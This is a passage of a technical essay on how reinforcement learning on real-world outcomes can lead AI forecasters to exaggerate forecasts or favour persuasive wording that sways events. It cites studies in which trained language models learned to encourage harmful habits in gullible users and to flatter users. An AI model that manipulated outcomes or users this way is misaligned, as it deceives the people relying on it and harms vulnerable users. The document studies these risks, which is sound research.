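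Only information from before the forecast's publication is safe to use in this way. A betting market's price on the evening before the vote would predict the outcome much better than earlier information, but if the forecast had already swayed some legislators, the price would reflect that. Subtracting the price would then remove part of the forecast's influence along with the noise.

Nobody could have resolved the remaining uncertainty when the forecast came out. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, proved that reward noise with an average of zero leaves the REINFORCE gradient correct on average and adds variance inversely proportional to the number of samples. In one of their examples, some noise remains however carefully each reward is measured, and the best policy is to collect many rough rewards rather than a few careful ones. Event outcomes are similar.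 Checking the official record twice may catch a clerical error, but only more resolved forecasts can average out the uncertainty in the vote itself.

Resolving more forecasts does not weaken the influence term, however. Timor and colleagues also proved that averaging cannot remove a systematic error in the reward if that error changes with the model's behaviour. Influence is such an error for a developer who wants only accurate forecasts, and more data makes it easier to distinguish from noise.

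### The information in each outcome

A better algorithm would still need this many forecasts, because each outcome contains very little information about α. Suppose a bill has a published forecast of 95%, and its chance of passing is 90.05% if α = 0.01 and 90% if α = 0. The log odds in favour of influence rise by 0.00056 if the bill passes and fall by 0.0050 if it fails. If α = 0.01, they rise by an average of only 0.0000014 per bill.

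This average is a standard measure of information, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, in units called *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For small effects it is approximately

α²τ² / (2q(1 − q)) nats per resolution

Information from independent resolutions adds up, and processing the data can't increase it. When there are enough resolutions for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, they always provide half a nat in total. An ideal observer who started with even odds would then typically reach odds of only about 1.6 to 1 in favour of influence. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes 4.6 nats, or about 3.3 million resolutions at α = 0.01. If α is ten times smaller, each resolution provides a hundredth of the information. An algorithm could learn faster by publishing more extreme forecasts, which would increase τ, but the number of resolutions needed scales as 1/α² for any algorithm.

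Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give a more general limit on the information in each sample in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They argue that in policy-gradient training, all the useful information is in the reward, which carries at most one bit per sample if it can take only two values. This limit applies to the Brier score, which can take only two values for a given forecast. The outcome of a 90% event carries about 0.47 bits on average, because it is usually the expected one. Only about 1/230,000 of that information is about whether α is 0.01 or zero.

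A small amount of information can still change a model substantially. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise a language model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters. A model could learn to exaggerate its forecasts with about as few. The main limit is how slowly evidence accumulates from outcomes that exaggerating increases reward.

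The information bound applies only to what a model learns from outcomes. A language model may already have read about bank runs, bandwagon effects and studies of how polls affect turnout. If it expected its forecasts to be self-fulfilling and was trying to maximise its score, it could exaggerate from the first question, like the expert in Chan's model. A developer could also learn α from a separate experiment with more extreme forecasts. The count of resolved forecasts describes how long rewards alone take to favour influence clearly.

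### Signal and noise as training proceeds

The number of resolutions needed can also change during training. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, studied the variance of the REINFORCE gradient divided by the square of its average. If each update uses one resolution, this ratio is the number of resolutions needed for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. They calculated the ratio exactly for several simple control problems, such as steering a moving object to a target. In these problems and in tests with small neural networks, the ratio typically rose as the model approached the optimum. Training with sampled gradients tended to oscillate near the optimum, while training with exact gradients went smoothly.

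Forecasting shows the same pattern. When the model's average forecast for the 90% bills is 80%, the accuracy term reaches a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 after about 360 resolutions. At 89%, it takes nearly 60,000. At 90%, the accuracy term is zero, and the influence term takes at least 360,000 resolutions to reach the same ratio. So the influence term begins to matter just where the gradient is already hard to detect. At about 90.4%, the two terms cancel, leaving no net push.

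Training may also reduce the exploration spread by making a model's answers more consistent. Han and Yang found that the variance of the gradient grows as 1/τ² as the spread τ shrinks. If τ falls from 5 points to 1, the count at α = 0.01 rises from 360,000 to 9 million. In some of their problems, a perfect baseline prevents this growth, but a baseline with a lasting error does not. No baseline can predict the chance element in an outcome, so the growth is unavoidable for forecasts. *Entropy regularization*, a common technique that rewards a model for varied outputs, would stop τ from shrinking too far. In a live forecaster, it would also keep the noise from obscuring the influence term.

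A more general limit comes from Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a study of why language-model agents sometimes drift into generic reasoning that ignores the task in front of them. The researchers proved that the signal-to-noise ratio of a policy gradient from G samples is at most

√G × √(reward variance) / (standard deviation of the reward noise)

This limit is too loose to rule out fast learning about influence, because the reward variance includes the noise, which makes the fraction at least 1 however weak the signal is. But the same proof works for influence alone if the numerator includes only the differences in expected reward that influence causes. For the bill, these differences have a standard deviation of 0.0004, compared with 0.24 for the noise. The limit becomes √G/600, which again gives 360,000, provided each sample has its own outcome.

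Wang and colleagues recommend training on the prompts with the highest reward variance, since those prompts gave the strongest task gradients in their experiments. They acknowledge that high variance can also come from noise. With real-world outcomes, high variance would nearly always be noise as far as influence is concerned, because influence accounts for only about one part in 360,000 of the variance in the bill's reward.

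The influence term affects training even before it becomes statistically significant. Every update that meets the publication and credit conditions includes the term on average, along with much larger noise. Wang and colleagues show that updates consisting of pure noise typically move a model's parameters by a distance that grows with the square root of the number of updates. A constant push moves them in direct proportion to that number. If nothing else acts on the model, the push has moved it as far as the noise has after about 360,000 resolutions at α = 0.01, and farther after that. This is roughly three times as many resolutions as in the larger training run by Turtel and colleagues.

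## Whether the push adds up over repeated training or levels off

Since training applies the influence term whether or not it is statistically significant, even a short run is slightly more likely to move a model with the push than against it. In the bill example, if nothing else acts on the model, the chance that it moves with the push is about 57% after 10,000 resolutions, 84% after 360,000 and 98% after 1.44 million.

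This combination of a steady push and random noise is called a *random walk with drift*. The push eventually outweighs the noise unless something pulls the model back. The pressure to be accurate pulls back the forecast, but it may not pull back other things the model publishes, such as the wording of an explanation.

### When accuracy pulls back

Suppose a model keeps forecasting similar bills, all with the fixed point p*, and its average forecast is x above p*. In the straight-line model, the accuracy term is −2(1 − α)x and the influence term is α(2p* − 1) + 2αx. Together:

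slope = α(2p* − 1) − (2 − 4α)x

The left part is a constant push, and the right part is a pull that grows with distance. They cancel at the *resting shift*:

x = α(2p* − 1) / (2 − 4α)

For p* = 0.9 and α = 0.01, this is 0.0041, so the forecast settles at about 90.4%, the highest-scoring forecast from before. The event's probability rises by only 0.004 percentage points, or about one extra bill in 24,500.

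If the model begins at 80%, each update closes, on average, the same fraction of the remaining gap to 90.4%, so the model doesn't first learn the honest forecast and then start to exaggerate. By the time a run is within a tenth of a point of 90.4%, it has already made most of the shift. Treutlein and Hudson point out that, instead of relying on score-function updates, a model could learn to estimate the score for each possible forecast from randomly sampled forecasts, then choose the one with the highest estimate. This would also lead to the highest-scoring forecast.

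The push levels off only because α is small. The resting forecast for these bills is 95% at α = 0.1 and 100% at α = 1/6 or above. At α = 0.5, the pull back toward a resting forecast disappears because the extra reward from moving the event grows as fast as the penalty for being wrong.

More resolutions make the resting shift steadier, not larger. How steady it gets depends on the *learning rate* η, which here means how far the average forecast moves per unit of estimated slope. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, worked out the simplest case, in which a quantity is pulled toward its optimum with strength d and each slope estimate has noise with standard deviation σ. At a constant learning rate, the quantity never settles. It keeps fluctuating around the optimum with variance

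ησ² / (d(2 − ηd))

The pull shrinks disturbances from earlier updates, but each update adds a new one. Longer training therefore removes the effect of the starting point but not the *noise floor* that these new disturbances create.

For the bills, d = 1.96. With an exploration spread of 5 points, σ is about 4.8, which is 600 times the push of 0.008. At η = 0.0001, the average forecast fluctuates with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about six times the resting shift. Its long-run average is still 90.4%, but at any moment it could easily be 88% or 93%.

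Setting the wandering equal to the shift gives the learning rate at which neither dominates:

η ≈ 2 / (dn)

Here n is the number of resolutions needed for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, or 360,000. The result is about 0.0000028, close to 1/n. At any higher rate, random wandering exceeds the shift. This makes sense because a model trained at a constant rate η in effect averages over roughly its last 1/η resolutions, and it needs to average over 360,000 of them to hold a shift this small steady. (A language model's learning rate applies to its individual weights, so these values aren't comparable with the ones that developers report.)

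Larger batches raise the threshold. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) derives the same kind of resting distribution for models with many parameters. The variance is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size. If each update averages 1,000 independent resolutions, the threshold for the bills rises to about 0.0028, but the total number of resolutions involved stays the same.

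Developers often reduce the wandering on purpose. Hu and colleagues compare two common ways of doing so:

- **Lowering the learning rate over time.** Under one schedule they analyze, the variance falls in proportion to 1/t after t updates. For the bills, the wandering would match the resting shift after 360,000 resolutions and be a tenth of it after 36 million.
- **Averaging the model's recent weights.** This leaves the training path alone and smooths the version that the developer uses. At η = 0.0001, an average over roughly the last 10,000 updates would cut the wandering from 2.4 points to 1.4. Getting it down to 0.4 would take an average over about 175,000.

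Both methods make the final model more consistent but keep the influence shift, because the noisy path fluctuates around an average that includes the shift. A developer who reduces the noise at the end of training therefore gets a model that exaggerates more consistently.

The same paper gives a reason to be careful about attributing a small shift to influence. If the pull is stronger on one side of the optimum than on the other, noise alone moves the average position away from it, and averaging the weights doesn't correct this. The Brier score pulls evenly on a forecast, but a language model produces its forecast through many weights, and the pull on those may well be uneven. Lowering the learning rate would be one way to tell the two effects apart, because it would shrink a shift caused by noise but not the shift that influence leaves once training settles.

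### When accuracy does not pull back

A *flat direction* is a change to the model that leaves the accuracy of its forecasts the same. A plausible example is a change in how the model words the explanation published with a forecast. Suppose the model always forecasts 90% for these bills, but sometimes writes that a bill is "likely" to pass and sometimes that it is "all but certain" to. Suppose the stronger phrase raises the bill's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points, as much as a 10-point higher forecast would at α = 0.01. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured such an effect.

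Expected reward rises by 2p − 1 per unit increase in the event's probability q, or 0.8 here, so the stronger phrase gets 0.0008 more reward on average. If readers see the explanation and the update credits it with the reward that follows, training makes the phrase slightly more common. Rewarding accuracy doesn't prevent this, because the wording can change while the forecast stays the same. If bills now pass 90.1% of the time, the model can learn to forecast 90.1%, which improves its score further.

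To see how fast this happens, let the model's preference for the stronger phrase be the logarithm of the odds that it uses it. When it uses both phrases equally often, a score-function update changes this preference by 0.0002η on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12η. If the push and noise stay constant, the totals after T resolutions are:

drift = 0.0002ηT
wandering = 0.12η√T

The drift and the wandering are equal when T is (0.12/0.0002)², which is again 360,000. After 36 million resolutions, the drift would be ten times the wandering. The learning rate cancels out of this comparison, so unlike in the previous case, no learning rate is high enough to keep the wandering larger than the drift permanently.

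The push on this one choice fades as the stronger phrase approaches 100% use. At a learning rate of η = 0.01, the average push would take about 3 million resolutions to raise the phrase's use from 50% to 95%, and there is about a 1 in 3,500 chance that noise at some point drives its use below 5%. At η = 0.1, the push would take only about 310,000 resolutions, but that chance rises to 44%. Once use fell below 5%, the model would rarely sample the phrase and would get little evidence about its effect, so recovery could take very long. A slower, less noisy training run is therefore more likely to end up with the persuasive wording.

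A single phrase can add only 0.1 point, but an explanation can vary in many other ways, including which facts it mentions, what comes first and whether it includes advice. Each of these could be another flat direction, so accuracy doesn't limit their combined effect.

Other parts of training do set limits, such as *weight decay*, which shrinks each weight slightly at every update and so acts along flat directions too. If the preference for the phrase were a single weight, with a decay coefficient of 0.01, use of the phrase would level off at 50.5%. In a real model, the preference depends on many weights, and decay pulls them toward zero, where the wording may not be neutral.

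Another is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which developers often include in reinforcement learning. If the penalty has weight β and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, the best policy multiplies the initial odds of using the phrase by e^(0.0008/β). Use of the phrase then rises from 50% to 52% if β = 0.01, or to 69% if β = 0.001.

This ceiling holds only while the starting model stays the same. If a developer begins each training run from the previous model and measures the penalty from that model, the odds multiply again with each run. With β = 0.01, ten complete runs would bring the phrase to 69%, and fifty to 98%.

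OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that grew across several generations of models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins tended to score higher on this reward than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

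The habit also spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. During training, creature words became more common in answers without the Nerdy prompt too, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the models' answers then became training examples for later models, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and also tended to mention goblins.

The case shows that a reward can build up a wording habit that has little to do with the task and can outlast the setting that produced it. It is weaker evidence that a push as small as the one in the bill example would do the same, because OpenAI describes the rewards for creature metaphors as particularly high, though it doesn't give their size. Those rewards also came from a signal that scored the text directly, without the randomness of a vote in a legislature.

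Many developers store weights in a 16-bit format called *bf16*. If the optimizer works directly on these weights, rounding can erase tiny updates before they add up. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) explains that a bf16 weight changes only if the step exceeds half the gap to the next number the format can represent. That threshold is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's size, depending on the weight.

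*Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) measured how often rounding erases weight updates in models that control robots. In one of them, π0.5, rounding erased between 96.7% and 99.7% of the updates at every point checked. Rounding can also erase weight decay, because each decay step is a tiny fraction of the weight. Weight decay limits drift, so low precision can remove that limit as well as part of the drift.

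However, low precision is not a dependable safeguard against a slow push. Rounding acts on each step as a whole, so it doesn't separate the push from the noise. If every step for a weight is too small to survive rounding, the weight doesn't change. If noise makes some steps large enough to survive, slightly more of them will go in the direction of the push. Many training systems also keep a 32-bit *master copy* of the weights, where small steps add up. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that these steps eventually become visible in the 16-bit version, although any one of them may leave it unchanged.

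### Refitting without an influence term

A developer can leave out the influence term by treating recorded outcomes as fixed labels, as Wisconsin's education department did. The forecasts still affect the outcomes, and the outcomes affect the next forecasts. This loop could conceivably amplify a small influence into a large one.

With weak influence it can't. Suppose a change in public opinion would make a bill 1 point more likely to pass whatever the forecast. The refitted forecast rises by 1 point, which makes the bill another α points more likely to pass, and the next refit adds that too. The total is

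1 + α + α² + … = 1/(1 − α)

The loop turns a 1-point change into 1.01 points at α = 0.01, and would turn the same change into 10 points at α = 0.9 unless the forecast reached 100% first.

*Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), the founding paper of this field, compares this loop with training for the best score, using the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the published forecast. Let μ be the coin's distance from 50% when the forecast is 50%. Refitting leads to a forecast μ/(1 − α) away from 50%, while the highest-scoring forecast is μ/(1 − 2α) away. The table applies these formulas to an event that would have a 70% chance after a forecast of 50%.

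| α | Refitting leads to | Highest-scoring forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 70.02% | 70.04% |
| 0.01 | 70.2% | 70.4% |
| 0.1 | 72.2% | 75.0% |
| 0.25 | 76.7% | 90.0% |

The forecasts in the middle column are honest, since each equals the event's probability after publication. The forecasts in the right column are exaggerated, but only slightly when influence is weak. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved a general limit on how far apart the two can be. For a single forecast under the Brier score, that limit is α, or 1 percentage point when α = 0.01.

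They also proved that repeated refitting converges to a single stable point if the outcomes respond weakly enough and the loss function has enough curvature. For one forecast scored by the Brier rule, this requires the influence slope, α, to stay between −1 and 1. Each refit then multiplies the remaining error by α. At α = 0.01, a forecast of 80% for the bills would become 89.9% after one refit and 89.999% after two. At α = 0.9, it would take 44 refits to remove 99% of the initial error.

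Real refits use a limited number of noisy outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a proof that a model updated on one outcome at a time still converges if the learning rate falls on a suitable schedule. Influence weakens the pull toward the stable point but doesn't eliminate it. In the bill example, the pull is 1% weaker. They also report that publishing the new model after every update works well when influence is weak, but that collecting more outcomes between publications makes the model converge faster when influence is strong.

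The curvature condition matters even when the influence is tiny. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example with a loss that is a straight line in the model's parameter, so the best fit is always at one end of the allowed range. Refitting can then jump between the two ends forever, however weak the influence. The Brier score has the necessary curvature in the forecast, but that doesn't guarantee curvature in every weight of a large model.

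Repeated training can also fail to converge if readers' response jumps at a cutoff. Suppose officials always prevent a crisis when its forecast probability is at least 50%, and the crisis always happens otherwise. A refitted model would alternate between 0% and 100%, because no forecast matches the outcome it leads to. The risk labels in Wisconsin had cutoffs of this kind, though with much smaller estimated effects.

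In a simulation of loan applicants who adjust their finances to look more creditworthy, the same researchers found that refitting converged within a few rounds when the influence was small but did not converge when it was large. A version that took one gradient step per round also converged for small influences, even though none of the influence levels tested met the theorem's condition. The condition is therefore stricter than necessary, at least in that simulation.

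Weak influence also rules out self-fulfilling forecasts, or fixed points, that are far apart. If 60% and 90% were both fixed points, raising the forecast by 30 points would also raise the event's probability by 30 points, an average slope of exactly 1. A slope that is always below 1 therefore allows only one fixed point. In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the slope at the middle fixed point of 60% is about 1.2, so refitting from 61% would lead to 90%, while refitting from 59% would lead to 10%. A slope of 0.01 can't produce this split. Even if the probability changed in a single jump, a total effect of 1 point would keep any fixed points within 1 point of each other.

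These results assume that readers respond to the same forecast in the same way each time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions that relax this assumption. In one, by Brown and colleagues, a model's effects build up over time, and refitting still converges under a similar condition. In another, by Góis and colleagues, inaccurate predictions reduce people's trust, which changes how much influence the predictions have. That could eventually restrain a forecaster that exaggerates a lot, but readers are unlikely to notice an error of 0.4 points.

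The choice of training method matters more for wording. When outcomes are fixed labels, changing the explanation but not the forecast number leaves the score the same, so training doesn't favor the more persuasive phrase. Noise may still change how often the model uses that phrase, but not in a consistent direction.

### How large the error can get

A developer who does train for the best score might hope to choose a scoring rule that rewards honesty more strongly. Oesterheld and colleagues studied how far this can work. For the Brier score with two outcomes, their bound on the error of the highest-scoring forecast works out to α times the forecast's distance from 50%. At α = 0.01, the error is at most half a percentage point. Their calculations show that the error reaches this bound in the worst cases when α is at most 0.5.

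The logarithmic score, which rewards a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, does somewhat better. Its largest error at α = 0.01 is about 0.22 points, for a forecast near 82%. For the bills, it cuts the error from 0.4 points to 0.2. However, the same error matters more near 0% or 100%, because it changes the odds more there. The researchers found that errors under this score remain large near those extremes when measured in log-odds.

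With only two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. The rule Oesterheld and colleagues use in their proof has stakes that grow exponentially with the forecast, which soon becomes impractical. A short calculation for α = 0.01 shows that keeping the error to a tenth of a point requires a penalty about 5 times as large for a misreport near 67% as for the same misreport near 50%. Keeping it to a hundredth of a point requires a penalty about 17 million times as large. They proved that every rule that guarantees a small error has this problem in some form, and they warn that a model trained this way may forecast much worse where the stakes are low.

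With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error. As influence weakens, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to it. This is because a forecast of two outcomes can only go up or down, but with three, the model can also shift probability between outcomes to reach a different forecast that would score equally well if both were honest. In a race with three candidates, it might move a little probability from the second candidate to the third. If that led voters to rally behind the leader, the race would become more predictable, and the gain in score could outweigh the small loss from misreporting.

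The guaranteed minimum error is very small, though. The constant in their proof is √6/192, which makes the minimum about 0.013 times the strength of the influence, or about a hundredth of a percentage point at α = 0.01. That minimum is 1/64 of their upper bound for the Brier score with three outcomes. The true minimum could be anywhere between the two bounds, so the theorem rules out a perfect scoring rule but doesn't show that a good one would leave a serious error.

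The same paper reports much larger errors in simulations with five outcomes. The researchers generated 1,000 random ways for the outcome probabilities to depend on the forecast, and found the forecast with the best expected Brier score in the 948 cases that finished in time. On average, its straight-line distance across all five probabilities was 0.100 from the true probabilities and 0.152 from the fixed point. The researchers conclude that errors above 5 to 10% are common in this setting.

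Forecasts in these simulations influenced outcomes far more strongly than most public forecasts probably do. The paper's regression line implies an average strength of about 0.56, meaning that a change in the forecast could change the outcome probabilities by up to 56% as much. Extending that line down to a strength of 0.01 would give a negative error, which is impossible, so the line can't be used to estimate the error when influence is weak. The upper bound still applies at that strength and limits the error to 0.009, less than a tenth of the average error in the simulations.

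## How features shared across questions combine or cancel the push

The figure of 360,000 resolutions for an influence slope of 0.01 assumes that all the questions are alike. Real question sets mix bills with interest rates, elections and product launches. A model that learned about each kind separately would rarely see enough outcomes of any one kind. But a neural network uses the same weights for all its forecasts, so an update on one question also changes its answers to others.

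### How an update on one question changes another

Write gᵢ for the gradient of the forecast on question i, a list of how fast that forecast rises as each weight rises. Training on question j moves the weights by ηsⱼgⱼ, where η is the learning rate and sⱼ is the estimated slope of the reward. For small steps, the forecast on question i then changes by

Δpᵢ ≈ η sⱼ (gᵢ · gⱼ)

The dot stands for the *inner product*, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The two forecasts move in the same direction if this sum is positive and in opposite directions if it is negative.

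Suppose a model has only two weights. Raising either weight by 0.001 raises its forecast for a farm bill by 0.1 point, so the farm gradient is (1, 1). Only the first weight affects its forecast for a fisheries bill, so that gradient is (1, 0). If training on the farm bill adds 0.001 to both weights, the farm forecast rises by 0.2 points and the fisheries forecast by 0.1 point, although the fisheries question hasn't resolved. If the fisheries question is instead whether the bill will *fail*, its gradient is (−1, 0) and the forecast falls by 0.1 point. A forecast with the gradient (1, −1) wouldn't change.

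Dividing the inner product by the lengths of the two gradients gives their *cosine similarity*, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. For the farm and fisheries bills it is 0.71.

*GradAlign* (Yang, Du et al., 2026) used this relationship to choose training problems for a language model, preferring those whose gradients aligned with the average gradient on a small trusted set. One test replaced the rewards on half the problems with coin flips. These corrupted problems made up 18% of the problems chosen by alignment at the start of training and 30% after 100 steps. A method that preferred problems with pass rates near 50% picked 82% corrupted ones at the start, because coin-flip rewards also produce pass rates near 50%.

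The uncorrupted problems, however, had a strong signal, whereas a forecast's weak influence on its outcome is far too faint in a single resolution for anyone to sort forecasting questions by it individually.

### A thousand families of questions

Suppose a forecaster covers 1,000 families of questions, such as farm bills, interest-rate decisions and film openings. In every family the fixed point is 90%, α is 0.01 and the exploration spread is 5 points. One question from each family resolves every day, each with its own outcome. (Several forecasts on the same event would share its noise, which changes the arithmetic.)

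If each family had its own weight, each would need its own 360,000 resolutions, or 360 million overall. That would take nearly 1,000 years.

Suppose instead that a single weight raises or lowers all the forecasts together. Every resolution then adds to the estimate of the same push, so 360,000 in total are enough, which takes about a year. Each family contributes only 360 of them, which on their own would give a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.03.

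The shared weight also changes forecasts in families that did not contribute to it. If the developer adds a 1,001st family, its forecasts are exaggerated before its first outcome arrives.

This speed depends on the pushes having the same sign. Suppose influence is self-fulfilling in 60% of the families and self-defeating in the other 40%. The self-fulfilling families push the shared weight up by 0.008, and the self-defeating ones push it down by the same amount. The average push is then 0.0016, a fifth of its former size. The noise doesn't shrink, so the number of resolutions needed rises 25-fold, to 9 million.

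| Families with self-fulfilling influence | Net push compared with no cancellation | Total resolutions for a ratio of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 360,000 |
| 90% | 80% | 560,000 |
| 75% | 50% | 1.44 million |
| 60% | 20% | 9 million |
| 50% | 0% | No number is enough |

The pushes don't cancel if the model has a feature that distinguishes the two kinds of family. A *feature* here is a combined change to the weights that alters many answers in a recognizable way. If one feature raises forecasts in the self-fulfilling families and lowers them in the self-defeating ones, all 1,000 families push it in the same direction, and 360,000 resolutions are enough again.

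The feature doesn't have to represent influence itself. If most of the self-fulfilling questions were about financial markets and most of the self-defeating ones about public health, a feature that responds to the topic would be enough. If sorting by topic were correct for 90% of the families, the push would be 80% of its full size, as in the table's 90% row.

A feature that distinguishes the influential families matters even more when influence is rare. Suppose α is 0.01 in 2% of the families and zero in the rest. A weight shared by all the families gets a fiftieth of the push on average and needs 900 million resolutions. A feature that affects only the influential 2% gets the full push from each of their resolutions, so it needs 360,000 resolutions from those families, or 18 million across all families.

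### Which features get a push

The influence term α(2p − 1) changes sign at p = 50%, so its effect on a feature depends on which forecasts the feature raises. Suppose influence is self-fulfilling in all 1,000 families, half with fixed points of 90% and half with fixed points of 10%. A "say yes more" feature raises every forecast. The 90% families push it up and the 10% families push it down by the same amount, so it gets no net push.

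A "be more confident" feature raises forecasts that are above 50% and lowers those that are below it. On self-fulfilling questions, the influence term favors both changes, so these questions all push the feature in the same direction. Self-defeating questions push it toward hedging.

Whether the pushes on "say yes more" cancel depends on the question set. If 70% of the families had fixed points of 10%, the feature would get a net push toward "no" at 40% of full strength. A developer could restore the balance by asking each question in both forms, such as whether a bill will pass and whether it will fail. That wouldn't affect the push toward confidence, because a forecast of 90% in one form is a forecast of 10% in the other.

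In explanations, too, a habit of always arguing for "yes" would raise reward on some questions and lower it on others, but a habit of arguing for whichever outcome the model gives the higher probability could raise reward on all of them.

Sharing makes the push stand out sooner, but it doesn't move the forecasts farther where the accuracy term opposes the push. A shared weight receives both the accuracy and influence terms from every family, so the two still balance at the resting shift of 0.4 points for the 90% families. Cancellation makes the shift smaller. In the 60/40 mix of self-fulfilling and self-defeating families, forecasts that depend on a single shared weight would settle only 0.08 points above the fixed point. If a feature separated the two kinds, the forecasts would settle at about 90.4% in the self-fulfilling families and 89.6% in the self-defeating ones.

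Flat directions have no such balance point. If a stronger phrase earns slightly more reward in all 1,000 families, a shared preference for it can keep growing, even though each family provides only a thousandth of the evidence. The phrase may then also appear in explanations of rain forecasts, where it can't influence anything.

### Targeting some users or changing for everyone

The clearest evidence that such features matter comes from language models trained on user ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one environment, users described problems such as gambling or drug use to a therapy chatbot. "Gameable" users rewarded replies that encouraged the harmful habit, and the others rewarded better advice. Notes in the prompt about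 each user's character implied that the gameable users were easily persuaded.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

The researchers then changed the cues, with gameable users making up half the population:

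- **Favorite color.** The notes no longer mentioned gullibility, but gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target users faster than it had with the original notes. The researchers suggest that describing a user as gullible may have made the model more careful.
- **Subtle differences in the message.** The model struggled to distinguish the users after one message but had no trouble when the conversation had two turns.
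- **Identical opening messages.** Only the rest of the conversation could reveal the user's type. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

The results match the role of a distinguishing feature in the 1,000 families, and the color result shows that an arbitrary feature can be enough. But the signal was far stronger than one from a weak influence on a noisy event, because the simulated user's rating responded directly to the reply and the researchers removed much of the randomness by averaging over the simulator's possible ratings.

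Their training method also gave rare successes extra weight. From each set of 160 conversations, it used only the ten with the highest ratings and the ten with the lowest. If 2% of users were gameable, about three of the 160 conversations would involve one. If those three earned the highest ratings, they would supply three of the ten positive examples. An ordinary score-function update on forecasts has no such selection step.

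*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) followed up with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on an even mix of users. Each run used only 600 prompts, with five replies per prompt. GRPO could reinforce influence here because each reply received its own rating instead of sharing an outcome.

In the therapy environment, where the prompt described the users' vulnerability, larger models targeted gameable users less (the rank correlation between size and targeting was −0.84). In two environments where the models had to infer the user's type from writing style, larger models targeted gameable users more (0.81 and 0.72). The researchers changed one of these environments step by step to resemble the therapy environment. Larger models became less prone to targeting only after the researchers had both described the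 chatbot as a therapist and removed the differences in writing style.

This suggests that a more capable model may have more of the features needed to find where influence is rewarded. But having those features isn't enough if the model never tries the behavior. In the therapy environment, two models without safety training targeted users heavily, while safety-trained models of the same size did so little or not at all. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling, since this kind of reinforcement learning can strengthen only replies that the model already produces.

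These effects were also much larger than α = 0.01. In the bill example, a run of 3,000 replies, each with its own resolution, would have a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 only if α were about 0.11.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when the model can't easily tell users apart. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0% to 50% and tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members judge who is at fault in personal disputes.

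The model told at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong 3 to 4 percentage points more often for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training. With no validation-seekers, the rate didn't change. The rate rose by 11 points even among at-fault posters who explicitly asked for honesty, compared with 13 points among those who made no request.

The model could distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't at least as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with both groups. A shared confidence feature would similarly make forecasts more extreme without making the model confuse likely events with unlikely ones.

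When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model mostly targeted validation-seekers, siding with them at least 96% of the time whether or not they were at fault. It sided with other at-fault users less often than the original model did. When the goal was hidden, a classifier could predict it only poorly from a user's first message, with a balanced accuracy of 63%, where 50% is chance.

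The hidden-goal result also shows why opposite preferences may not cancel. Users who wanted to reflect on their own behavior might have rewarded criticism, but the model rarely criticized them in training, so their ratings seldom pushed against agreement. In live forecasting, self-defeating questions would likewise offset little of the push if the model hardly varied its forecasts on them.

It is still unclear whether an arbitrary cue is enough. Zhang and colleagues gave each type of user a meaningless tag in one training run, and the model did not learn to target users. But the model also settled into a different way of earning reward in that run, so the run doesn't clearly contradict the favorite-color result.

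A change to a deployed chatbot looks more like a general shift than targeting. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update on April 25, 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably more eager to please, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings were direct reactions to replies, so they probably gave a far stronger signal than a vote that a forecast barely affects.

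### The cost of an unknown direction

The count of 360,000 applies to a push along a known feature. Suppose instead that a model has d independent features and influence pushes along an unknown one of them. If each resolution adds equal noise along every feature, the total noise variance is d times as large, but the push is the same size.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give an approximate formula for how closely an estimated gradient points in the true direction:

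expected cosine similarity ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

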